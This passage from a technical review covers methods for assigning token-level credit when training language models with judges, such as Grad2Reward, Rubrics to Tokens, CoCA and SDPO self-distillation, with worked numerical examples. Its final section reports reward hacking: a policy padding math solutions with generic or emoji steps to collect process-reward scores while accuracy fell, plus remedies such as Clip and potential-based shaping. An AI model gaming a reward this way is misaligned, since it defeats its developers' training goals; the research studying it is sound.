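An ablation replaced the attribution score with the gradient's overall size, ignoring its direction. The paper reports that this still clearly beat GRPO, but the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Compared with the GRPO scores in the main results, the size-only versions show no clear gain. One scored 38.7 on HealthBench against GRPO's 39.5, and 55.6 on ResearchQA against GRPO's 53.1. So on HealthBench the benefit seems to come from the particular formula. On ResearchQA the size-only version did slightly better than the full method, so the benefit may have come from something else, such as the use of returns. Testing a version with equal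 shares would help settle this, because it would keep the returns but remove the judge's attributions.

Tests with an answer key provide little evidence. A policy trained on science questions scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 24.7% for GRPO, but guessing on this four-option exam would give about 25%.

The results in mathematics are better. *Grad2Reward* divided the score of an outcome reward model, and a 7B policy trained this way solved 77.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 76.0% for the best of three methods based on process reward models. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, it solved 65.0% and that method solved 70.0%. This version also adds the entire outcome score to the last token, which largely removes that token's penalty for coming last. In the chest-pain example, the same change would raise the return of "now" from 0.1 to 1.1, well above the new pooled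 mean of 0.79.

Wu, Tan and colleagues likewise gave every token the undivided score as a base, because attributions are noisy, and added a bonus proportional to the token's share of the influence on its step. They added these rewards directly to the advantage, without summing them into returns, so a token's position had no effect.

### Training a classifier to find the relevant tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* is about following detailed instructions, such as a prompt that demands a formal tone, a maximum length and a particular opening. A program checks the criteria it can, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 judges the rest. The classifier then reads the response once for each criterion and scores each token's relevance to that criterion from 0 to 1. The training code multiplies this score by +1 if the response met the criterion and by −1 if it didn't. Unlike *Grad2Reward*, this method can therefore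 penalize particular words.

The developers trained the classifier on 62,714 examples, which had to include responses that broke a criterion. To get these, they had GPT-5.2 rewrite good responses with the smallest change that would break the criterion. They also had a smaller model answer the prompt without seeing that criterion, so that it would probably break it by accident.

A language model then labelled the tokens relevant to each criterion, using fixed rules. If a criterion, such as a word limit, applies to the whole response, every token is relevant. If it requires a particular element, the words that supply that element are relevant. If it forbids something, the offending words are relevant.

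Suppose the prompt forbids the word "ride" and the policy writes "Lila can ride bikes". The classifier gives the four words relevances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The response breaks the criterion, so the token rewards are −0.1, −0.1, −0.9 and −0.1. The code standardises these within the response by subtracting their mean, −0.3, and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.346. "Ride" gets −1.73 and each of the other words gets +0.58.

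With several criteria, the code averages these values across the criteria. It then adds half of this token-level advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = 1.0\,\hat A_i^{\text{response}} + 0.5\,\hat A_{i,t}^{\text{token}}.$$

If this response is one of three failures in a group of four, its GRPO advantage is −0.58. The combined advantage is about −1.44 for "ride" and −0.29 for the other words. The update still discourages the other words, but only a fifth as strongly as "ride".

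### Standardising within one response or across the group

The response-level part of the formula is necessary because standardising within a response removes any information about how good the response is. The token-level advantages average zero in every response, so they can only move credit from one part of a response to another.

The alternative is to pool the tokens of every response, as *Grad2Reward* does with returns. Long responses then dominate the mean and standard deviation because they contain more tokens. Suppose a 10-token response has a reward of −0.3 on every token and a 90-token response has +0.3 on every token. The pooled mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the short response's tokens get normalized rewards of −3 and the long one's get +0.33. If the responses were equally long, their tokens would get −1 and +1.

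*Rubrics to Tokens* says this bias suppresses the signal from short responses. In the example, the bias amplifies that signal, at least for individual tokens. The paper's derivation does show that the long responses determine the baseline and the scale for the short ones.

Standardising within the response did better than pooling in almost every comparison, though pooling did better on one benchmark with Llama 3.2 3B. On two tests of instruction following, pooling lowered the share of prompts on which a Qwen3 4B policy met every criterion, from 34.7% to 31.0% on IFBench and from 47.5% to 44.7% on AdvancedIF. Both pooled results were worse than those of training with no token-level rewards.

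One drawback of standardising within the response is that it can reverse the sign of a token's reward. This again follows from the formula, not from the experiments. In the example above, "Lila", "can" and "bikes" start with small penalties and end with positive token-level advantages. If the response had met the criterion, small rewards would have become negative advantages, and the code would discourage every word that wasn't especially relevant. The response-level advantage usually outweighs this effect, but it is zero when all the responses in a group get the same reward.

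Standardising also discards the overall level of relevance. Relevances of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001 produce the same advantages as 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, with −1.73 on the third token if the criterion fails. This is a problem when the response lacks a required element, as in the paper's example of a response that begins with "Answer:" when the prompt requires "My Answer:". The labelling scheme treats every token of that response as irrelevant, so a well-trained classifier should give relevances near zero. Standardising will magnify the tiny differences between them into full-sized rewards and penalties, unless the code adds a constant to the standard deviation or skips such cases.

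### Results on following instructions

The next table compares *Rubrics to Tokens* with the same training without token-level advantages. In both cases, a response earned a response-level reward only if it met every criterion. Each cell shows the percentage of prompts on which the policy met all the criteria, first without and then with token-level advantages. The MulDimIF cells show that benchmark's own accuracy measure instead.

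| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 83.0 → 85.2 | 33.0 → 34.7 | 74.3 → 76.8 | 47.3 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.7 → 82.3 | 32.0 → 32.3 | 69.4 → 71.8 | 32.1 → 32.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2 → 79.5 | 24.2 → 26.2 | 66.8 → 68.6 | 35.3 → 38.0 |

The average gain is 1.8 points. The gains on IFEval deserve the most weight because programs check its criteria, whereas a language model grades AdvancedIF. A second set of experiments used the share of criteria met as the response-level reward. The average gain was larger, at 3.2 points, partly because training without token-level advantages became unstable for Llama 3.2 3B.

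These gains depend on crediting the right tokens. When the developers gave the tokens random weights, Qwen3 4B scored 70.4% on IFEval, compared with 83.0% when trained without token-level advantages and 83.4% before training. When the labels came from a simpler prompt, which asked the annotating model for the most relevant passages without the fixed scheme, IFEval rose to 85.0% but IFBench fell to 31.0%.

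### Giving each criterion its own credit

*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of reversed signs. It first computes a separate credit for each criterion by comparing the response with its group's average. Suppose a criterion carries half of a rubric's total weight, and three of four responses meet it. The one that fails gets a credit of 0.5 × (0 − 0.75), or −0.375. The code then multiplies this credit by a positive weight for each token, and the weights average 1. With weights of 1/3, 1/3, 3 and 1/3, the tokens get −0.125, −0.125, −1.125 and −0.125. No token gets positive credit for a criterion that the response failed, and the average is still −0.375.

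The drawback is that this credit is zero when every response in the group fails the criterion. In that case, *Rubrics to Tokens* would still penalise the offending word.

Separate credits for each criterion matter because a response often does well on some criteria and badly on others. In Zhu and colleagues' medical training runs, 54.6% of responses had at least one criterion whose credit had the opposite sign to the response's overall advantage. *CoRT* divides only the overall advantage, so every token in a response gets credit of the same sign.

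*CoCA* averaged 64.5% on seven medical and scientific test sets, compared with 60.3% for equal weights. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the average fell to 53.1%, below the untrained model's 55.3%. Together with the random-weight result in *Rubrics to Tokens*, this is good evidence that misplaced credit is worse than equal credit for every token. On the two test sets that are exams with answer keys, *CoCA* beat equal weights by 3.8 and 2.8 points.

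### What a developer needs for each method

*Grad2Reward* computes gradients inside the judge, so it requires the judge's weights and can't use commercial models that return only text. It needs no annotation or additional training, but it has to run a backward pass through the judge for every criterion that a response meets.

*Rubrics to Tokens* uses only the verdict, so it works with any judge, including a commercial model or a program. But a developer has to produce the annotated examples and train the classifier. Running the classifier takes fairly little compute. In a 500-step training run with Qwen3 4B, it added 118 GPU-hours to a total of 1,393, or 8.5%. Adapting the method to a new kind of task may take more effort, since the examples all concern instruction following. The paper lists as an open problem how to build a classifier that works across tasks without new annotation.

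## How can a model that has read the feedback score each token?

A self-teacher is the policy itself after reading the feedback, and it scores each token by how much the feedback changed that token's probability. The judge only has to write text, without quoting spans or exposing its gradients, so it can be a commercial model and can reason at length before it comments.

### Scoring the same response twice

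Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the version that later papers use as their baseline. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback was "Don't include n," with no code or corrected answer. With this feedback in the prompt, most tokens of the answer kept roughly the same probability, but the part of the code that includes n became less likely.

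The self-teacher's prompt contains the question, a correct response from the same group if there is one, any output from the environment (such as an error message), and an instruction to solve the question correctly. Scoring the original response takes one more forward pass, which is much faster than generating another response.

### From reverse KL to an advantage

The aim of training is for the policy to give the same next-token probabilities without the feedback as the self-teacher gives with it. At one position in the response, let π(v) be the policy's probability for a candidate token v, and q(v) the self-teacher's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch:

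$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}.$$

This order, with the policy first, is the reverse KL. It averages over the tokens that the policy itself would choose. The loss adds up these divergences over the response and treats q as fixed, so that training doesn't pull the self-teacher back toward the policy. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\sum_v \nabla\pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}+\sum_v\nabla\pi(v).$$

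The second sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇π(v) equals π(v)∇log π(v), a step that reduces the loss follows

$$-\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\sum_v \pi(v)\,A(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v),\qquad A(v)=\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}.$$

This is the policy gradient again, with the log ratio as the advantage.

In the algebra response, the feedback lowered the probability of the stray minus sign from 0.6 to 0.1, which gives an advantage of −1.79. If the only alternative is to write no sign, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, for an advantage of +0.81. The update therefore also promotes the token the policy should have written, which an explicit mark on a span can't do. SDPO computes these advantages for the 100 most probable tokens at each position.

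That may help with omissions. If the self-teacher has read the comment that the ten-word summary of the novelist's post leaves out the fear of rejection, it could raise the probability of "fears" where the policy wrote "needs".

SDPO doesn't sum these advantages into returns, so a token isn't penalised for coming last. Hübotter and colleagues tried a version that accounts for each token's effect on later positions, but it brought no measurable gain.

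The log ratio has no lower limit. A token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0001 gets a score of −8.5. For stability, the developers replaced the reverse KL in their experiments with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is symmetric. They also kept the self-teacher's weights from changing quickly. On a programming benchmark, a self-teacher with the policy's current weights reached 36.1% before training diverged. A self-teacher frozen at the start of training reached 48.8%, and one that blended the initial and current probabilities reached 50.6%.

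### Results with tests and verified answers

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. GRPO's final score was 41.2%, and SDPO reached that score with a quarter as many generated responses.

The science and tool-use tasks had no written feedback, so SDPO used a successful response from the same group instead. SDPO averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%, and scored higher in seven of ten comparisons across two models. The largest gain was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO's score rose to 67.7% when the developers tuned its settings for that task alone. SDPO scored about three points lower than GRPO in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo3-7B. On average, SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's.

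Hübotter and colleagues also separated the effect of the feedback's information from the effect of its placement, which *Text2Grad* did not do. They averaged SDPO's token advantages into one number per response, which keeps the information but discards the placement, and this still beat GRPO. Separate advantages for each token did better, and advantages for all 100 candidate tokens at each position did better still. Both the richer feedback and its placement therefore contributed to the gain.

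Including a correct solution in the prompt also helped. After 60 training steps, SDPO reached 39.9% with only the test output, 42.6% with only a correct solution from the policy, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered the score with both to 44.5%, because the self-teacher then tended to repeat that attempt. SDPO may therefore work less well on open-ended tasks, where the prompt may have only a judge's comments and no correct solution.

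SDPO depends on the policy's ability to use feedback. With the smallest Qwen3 models it barely beat GRPO, and its lead grew with model size up to 8B. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Combining 90% of GRPO's advantage with 10% of SDPO's helped the 0.6B model but slightly hurt the 8B model. In an outside comparison, *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that SDPO averaged 38.8% on eight mathematics, science and reasoning tests, slightly below GRPO's 39.6%. Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which has no instruction training and may therefore make poorer use of feedback.

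However, the self-teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on individual programming problems that it almost never solved, even in 64 attempts. On almost all of these problems, fewer than 1% of the self-teacher's answers were right. Yet on the nine hardest, the model found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases when it was repeatedly updated with SDPO, compared with 41.5% when it was sampled without updates.

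### Feedback from a judge

The feedback in all these results came from programs or verified answers. Hübotter and colleagues mention judges as a possible source, but they didn't test one and leave open-ended writing to future work.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains on critiques from a judge for puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. The policy reads the critique and writes a second response, and training makes that second response more probable from the original prompt alone. The method doesn't re-score the original response. It weights the second response by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts were right and the revision is right, every token of the revision gets a weight of 0.75. The method beat ordinary GRPO on all three kinds of task. This is good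 evidence that critiques are useful in training, but not that a self-teacher can turn them into token-level credit.

Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote feedback for Qwen3.5 policies with 2 or 4 billion parameters. SDPO with this feedback outperformed the untrained policy on all seven test sets. The gain was 1.1 points in physics, 11.9 in tool use and 16.4 on EmbodiedEval, an internal benchmark of how well a robot's planner follows behavioural guidelines.

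The judge behind these gains was given the correct answer or a list of criteria, so it was far better informed than a judge given only the response. The comparison also didn't include GRPO or any other method with a sparse reward, so it doesn't show that training with a self-teacher makes better use of a judge than training on a single score.

### Style and stock phrases

The scores, which should reflect only the feedback, also reflect differences in weights, because the self-teacher is usually a frozen or slowly updated copy of the policy. Suppose the policy starts a line with "So" 70% of the time and "Therefore" 30% of the time, while the self-teacher's figures are 40% and 60% with or without feedback. The log ratio then scores "So" at −0.56 and "Therefore" at +0.69. Training on these scores pushes the policy toward the self-teacher's preference for "Therefore", even though the feedback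 was about a sign error.

Log ratios can mislead even more when the teacher is a different model. In *TRAC*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model as the teacher, without giving it feedback, and found that even Qwen3-32B sometimes gave wrong solutions higher average rewards than right ones. They suggest that the teacher may be unable to solve the problem or may give low probability to a valid but unfamiliar approach. As part of their remedy, they discard the teacher's rewards for a response when those rewards conflict with the verified result. Open-ended tasks have no verified result, so this step can't be used on them.

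Stock phrases are a separate problem, which Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, traced to what the log ratio measures. They assume that the probabilities with and without feedback belong to one consistent joint distribution, P, and that the self-teacher and the policy have the same weights. Bayes' rule then gives

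$$\log\frac{q(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}=\log\frac{P(z\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}{P(z\mid x,\,y_{<t})},$$

where x is the prompt, z the feedback and y_t the token at position t. A token's reward is therefore the amount by which it makes the feedback more predictable. If it raises the probability of the feedback from 0.2 to 0.3, its reward is log 1.5, or 0.41.

This interpretation works better for a reference answer than for a critique. A stray minus sign makes the comment "the last line has the wrong sign" more likely, so the minus sign should earn a positive reward. SDPO gives it a negative reward because SDPO prompts the model to write a corrected solution.

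A token can make the feedback more predictable without having much to do with the problem. In one programming example, `import` and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much reward as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues' remedy, CREDIT, scores the response again with the same feedback but an unrelated prompt, x′. It then subtracts a fraction of the resulting log-probability:

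$$R(v)=\log\frac{q(v\mid x)}{\pi(v\mid x)}-0.1\,\log q(v\mid x').$$

Suppose the feedback raises the probability of each of two candidate tokens for the same position by 40%, so both have a log ratio of 0.34. Under the unrelated prompt, one has a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01. Their corrected rewards are 0.41 and 0.80 respectively, so the token that is specific to this problem gets the larger reward.

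On five science and tool-use test sets, CREDIT raised SDPO's average from 66.0% to 67.0% with Qwen3-8B and from 63.8% to 68.2% with OLMo-3-7B. More than half of the OLMo gain came from biology, where the margins of error exceeded 11 points. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 48.1% to 49.8%. The extra pass added only about 1% to training time. Scores fell steadily as the correction's weight rose above 0.1, apparently because the correction also removed useful signal. The feedback consisted of tests and known answers, so it is unknown how much CREDIT would help when the feedback comes from a judge.

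### When the response takes another path

Feedback can also lose its effect partway through a response. Moeini and colleagues saw this on Trivia Fantasy, a set of 20 multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Once a response contained a wrong choice, the self-teacher tended to continue from it despite the feedback. Only the few tokens before the choice received a corrective signal.

Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, found that a short answer changes the self-teacher's probabilities much less than a full worked solution does. With a full solution in the prompt, the average size of the log ratio was as high as 0.90 per token. With only the answer to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it was 0.039, and most of the change came near the end of the response.

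Information theory gives a reason to expect this. An AIME answer is one of about 1,000 numbers, so it can supply at most 6.9 nats of information (the natural log of 1,000) about a whole response of roughly 500 tokens. A critique can supply much more because it can identify the faulty step.

Their method, Hindsight Self-Distillation, gives the self-teacher the answer and a successful response from the same group. Suppose another response to the fraction problem has the same first lines but ends in "x = 14". The two responses diverge at the minus sign, so the log ratio should be large there. In 512 failed responses, the log ratio was near zero before the first difference, peaked there, and faded over the next 15 to 20 tokens. About 55% of the total lay within eight tokens of the divergence, compared with less than a fifth when the self-teacher had only the answer.

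However, the first difference isn't necessarily the mistake. If one response begins "Call the numerator x" and the other "Let x be the numerator", they differ from the first word, although both openings are fine. The peak marks where the responses diverge, so it locates the error only if they match up to the error.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Policy and test set | GRPO | SDPO | Hindsight Self-Distillation |
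|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 24.5 | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, AIME 2024 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 41.6 | 43.7 | 46.8 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3.5 points is about one problem. The improvement over SDPO is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe SDPO as using environment feedback such as error messages, but the original already puts a successful response in the prompt when one exists. If they tested SDPO as they describe it, their baseline lacked an important part of the method.

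The method also needs a group that contains both successes and failures. In groups of eight with a 25% success rate, about 65% of responses fail and have a successful response in the same group. At a 2% success rate, only 13% do. On an open-ended task, a judge would have to decide which responses count as successful.

### Comparing the self-teacher with and without feedback

Moeini and colleagues address the problem of style by having the self-teacher score each candidate token once without the feedback and once with it, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. A habit that appears in both passes cancels out. In the earlier example, "So" and "Therefore" would both score zero.

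The obvious way to score the change is another log ratio, between the probability before the feedback, p₀, and after it, p₁. But this favours rare tokens, since a tiny increase can double a tiny probability. Moeini and colleagues use relative distance instead, which is the change divided by the largest change possible in that direction:

$$S=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0} & \text{if the probability rises,}\\[2ex]\dfrac{p_1-p_0}{p_0} & \text{if it falls.}\end{cases}$$

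The score ranges from −1 to 1. The next table applies both measures to two tokens and to the case where the policy writes any other token at that position.

| Change in the token's probability | Log ratio | Relative distance | Log ratio, anything else | Relative distance, anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.41 | −0.33 |

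If feedback supports one token more strongly than another, it should also count more strongly against the alternatives to that token. The log ratio breaks this rule. It gives the rise from 0.01 to 0.02 the higher score for support, but penalizes the alternatives by only 0.01, compared with 0.41 in the other row. Relative distance follows the rule, and Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori proved in 2013 that it is the only measure, apart from rescalings that keep the same order, that satisfies both this rule and three other conditions.

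The scoring rule can change which token a policy learns to prefer. Moeini and colleagues constructed examples in which feedback raises the probability of a wrong token from 0.01 to 0.012, and that of the correct token either from 0.40 to 0.60 or from 0.95 to 0.98. When the correct token starts at 0.95, its log ratio is only 0.03, against 0.18 for the wrong token, so the update favours the wrong one. When the correct token started at 0.95 in about 60% or more of the examples, repeated updates eventually made the policy prefer the wrong token. Relative distance gives the correct token 0.60 and the wrong one 0.002 in those examples, and the policy trained with it never came to prefer the wrong token.

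This flaw comes from using the log ratio between the two passes as a score, and SDPO's own log ratio does not share it. SDPO pulls the policy toward the probabilities the self-teacher assigns after the feedback, which are highest for the correct token in all of these examples.

### A bounded target

The scores then define a target for the policy. Moeini and colleagues look for the distribution with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the policy's current probabilities. The solution multiplies each of those probabilities by a factor that depends on the score:

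$$\pi^{\text{target}}(v)=\frac{\pi(v)\,e^{\beta S(v)}}{\sum_u \pi(u)\,e^{\beta S(u)}}.$$

The setting β controls how strongly the feedback counts. In the algebra response, the minus sign's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1 once the model has read the feedback, which gives it a score of −0.83. The alternative's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, for a score of +0.83. With β at 1, the target probabilities are 0.22 for the minus sign and 0.78 for the alternative. If the feedback changes nothing, all scores are zero, the target equals the policy and there is no update.

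Because the scores lie between −1 and 1, no probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2β), which is about 7.4 when β is 1. But the main experiments used a β of 10, which raises the limit to about 485 million, so the bound hardly restrains the probabilities. The target probability for the minus sign would be below one in ten million. A separate cap on the loss at each position probably does more to keep training stable.

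To address responses that take another path, Moeini and colleagues also train on responses that the self-teacher writes with the feedback in its prompt. These teach the policy how to continue after the correct choice, even if it rarely makes that choice itself. In the main experiments, half of the responses came from the policy and half from the self-teacher, weighted to correct for the mixture.

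### Results with judge-written feedback

The table gives scores in percent. W2S-OPD is a competing method that uses a log ratio to compare the self-teacher with and without feedback, and trains only on the policy's responses.

| Test set | Untrained | SDPO | W2S-OPD | Moeini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia Fantasy | 2.8 | 61.0 | 41.7 | 98.3 |
| EmbodiedEval | 57.3 | 73.7 | 60.8 | 82.1 |
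| Chemistry | 31.9 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 50.2 |
| Physics | 53.8 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 66.9 |
| Biology | 22.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| Materials science | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Tool use | 47.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 61.9 |

The gains in chemistry and physics are large, and both tests have answer keys. In biology, materials science and tool use, the confidence intervals overlap with those of the other methods. Trivia Fantasy tests the same 20 facts that the policy learned in training, so it measures recall.

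It isn't clear which part of the method produces the gains. W2S-OPD did no better than SDPO on most of the test sets, so cancelling out the self-teacher's habits wasn't enough by itself. Only the test on constructed examples changes the score and nothing else. For tool use, the source of the responses mattered little: scores varied by only 2.7 points as the policy's share of the responses went from 1 in 128 to 127 in 128. This suggests that the target accounts for most of the gain there. Training on tool use also lowered the policy's scores on the science questions below those of the untrained model at every value of β that Moeini and colleagues tried.

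EmbodiedEval is the only one of these benchmarks without an answer key, so it is the closest to the tasks for which developers need a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the responses, and a model from the same family wrote the training feedback. Some of the 8.4-point gain over SDPO could therefore reflect preferences that the two Gemini models share.

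## What changes when judged steps are added up into a reward?

When the scores of separate steps are added up, a policy can increase its reward by writing extra steps that the judge likes, whether or not they help solve the problem. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards by default, because a token's return is the sum of all the rewards from that token onward.

### Why a return leaves out earlier rewards

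A token can't affect rewards that the policy earned before writing it, so leaving those rewards out of its return shouldn't change what the policy learns. The mathematics confirms this under one condition. Take a reward r_k from an earlier point in the response. If it counted toward the update for token t, its average effect over all the tokens the policy might choose there would be

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,r_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=r_k\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=0.$$

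The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the earlier reward would add only noise.

r_k must not depend on the choice of token t, because otherwise we couldn't move it outside the sum. A judge that scores each step before the policy writes the next one meets this condition, but a judge that reads the finished response may not, because its score for an early passage can depend on what came later.

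Suppose the policy writes detective stories, and the judge gives a clue in the first paragraph +1 if the ending uses it and −1 if it doesn't. The policy's endings use the clue half the time, so the average reward is 0. It would rise to 1 if they always did. But the mark comes before the ending, so the ending's return is 0 whether or not it uses the clue, and the update doesn't favour endings that do. The clue itself gets +1 and −1 equally often, so on average the policy learns nothing, even though the judge marked every story correctly.

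Giving every token the total of all the marks would fix this, but it would lose the information about where the marks were placed. Here it is better to put the mark on the ending, where the story succeeds or fails. *Text2Grad* and RELC are both open to this problem because they combine a judge that reads the finished response with an algorithm that drops earlier rewards. How much it affects them in practice is unknown.

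### Do token rewards weigh early errors more?

*Text2Grad* calculates that a reward given 20 tokens before the end counts about 2.8 times as much as it would if all the token rewards were summed and given at the last token. From this theoretical result, the paper concludes that token-level feedback is nearly three times more effective for early credit assignment.

The factor of 2.8 comes from a PPO setting. PPO multiplies a reward by γλ for each token of delay, and here γλ is 0.95. A mark on the token itself counts in full, and the same mark 20 tokens later counts 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so the factor is 1/0.36, or 2.8. It is 1.05 for a mark one token before the end and 169 for a mark 100 tokens before it. If γ and λ are both 1, the factor is 1 at any distance.

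The figure measures how strongly one setting suppresses delayed rewards. A developer could remove that suppression without a judge, though this would make updates noisier. The calculation also leaves out the value model, which can locate an early error even when the only reward comes at the end.

Without discounting, placing each mark at its own token instead of giving the total at the end only removes that mark from the returns of later tokens. In the ten-word summary of the novelist's post, a total of +1 at the end would give every word a return of +1, whereas the placed marks give returns from +1 down to −3. When each mark depends only on the text up to that point, both versions have the same expected update, and the placed version is less noisy. Both train the policy to increase the sum of the marks, so good placement can't correct a sum that measures quality badly.

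### Why padding pays

Suppose the judge scores each step of a solution from −1 to 1. A wrong solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8. The policy then adds three trivial steps, such as restating the equation, and each one gets 0.9 because it contains nothing false. The table compares both versions with a correct three-step solution.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
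| Wrong, three steps | 1.0 | 0.33 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, with three trivial steps added | 3.7 | 0.62 | −0.8 |
| Correct, three steps | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded wrong solution above the correct one. Averaging them ranks the correct solution first, but the policy can still increase its reward by padding a wrong solution. Of the three methods, only taking the minimum score gives a reward that padding doesn't change.

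When step scores are added up, a policy can learn to collect them instead of solving the problem. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5B model on mathematics with PPO, adding a process reward model's step scores to a reward for correct answers. A correct answer was worth 5 and each step up to 1, so six high-scoring steps could bring more reward than a correct answer. After one pass through the training data, the policy solved 11.2% of the test problems, down from 24.9% before training. Rewarding only correct answers raised the figure to 30.6%.

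One of the policy's responses was to a problem about finding the tenth term of a number sequence. The response began with generic steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and went on to steps of a single word or emoji, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The process reward model had correctly rated these later steps as poor, but no score was below zero, so each step still raised the total, which reached 146.

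Two common remedies are to divide the reward by the number of steps and to subtract a fixed penalty for each step. When Gao and colleagues tried them on artificially padded solutions, both still gave some repetitive solutions a higher reward than the reference solution. Their own remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. Good steps then add nothing and bad steps lower the total, so padding can't raise the reward. Summing the unmodified step scores had done serious harm, while Clip combined with a second remedy brought accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point above training on correct answers alone.

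### Paying for the change in a score

There is an older way to pay for progress without paying for length. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 and called it potential-based shaping. Let Φ(s) be a score for the text so far, such as the estimated chance that the response will end up correct. Each step earns the change it makes to that score. With no discounting, the payments from step t to the last step T are

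$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\bigl[\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\bigr]=\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last scores remain in the sum.

For the algebra response, the score might be 0.6 before the first line and then 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1 after each line. The rewards are the changes in score, +0.1, 0, +0.1 and −0.7, which add up to −0.5, the final score minus the initial one. Trivial lines that leave the score at 0.7 add no reward, however many there are. The reward has to count falls in the score as well as rises. If it counted only rises, the policy could repeatedly make a mistake and correct it, gaining 0.6 each time the score recovered from 0.1 to 0.7.

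In the original theorem, Φ is zero once the response is finished. The shaping rewards from step t onward therefore add up to −Φ(s_t), which depends only on the text before that step. By the argument about earlier rewards, this sum has no effect on the expected update. Shaping can make learning faster, but the policy that was best for the original reward is still best.

Developers can also use the judge's verdict on the finished response as the last score. The total reward is then that verdict minus a constant, so the policy has the same goal as under a sparse reward from the same judge. Any faults in the verdict carry over to the total, so if the judge prefers long responses, padding raises the total.

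Gao and colleagues' second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. These rewards also telescope, but the return from any step is that step's own score, so the policy is still rewarded for a step that merely looks good. Delta limits this reward because the scores of extra steps no longer add up. It also breaks the condition for dropping earlier rewards, since each reward depends on a step the policy hasn't written yet. If every step received the total reward instead, that total would equal the first step's score, and no later step would be rewarded for its quality.

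### Can a reward model score an unfinished response?

Shaping needs a score that is meaningful for an unfinished response. Ordinary reward models don't provide one, because their training uses only the score at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested this by scoring the first halves of two responses and checking whether the higher score went to the one whose finished version people or a stronger model had preferred. For a standard reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, it did 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. This is a reason for caution about methods such as *RED*, which credit each token with the change in a reward model's score.

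Nikulkov added two terms to the training loss, one that pulls each token's score toward the final score and one that pulls it toward the next token's score. Both teach the model to predict the final score from the text so far, which is what a value model does. Accuracy on half-finished responses rose to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete ones stayed at about 92.5%. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The new model's score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the later numbers were correct.

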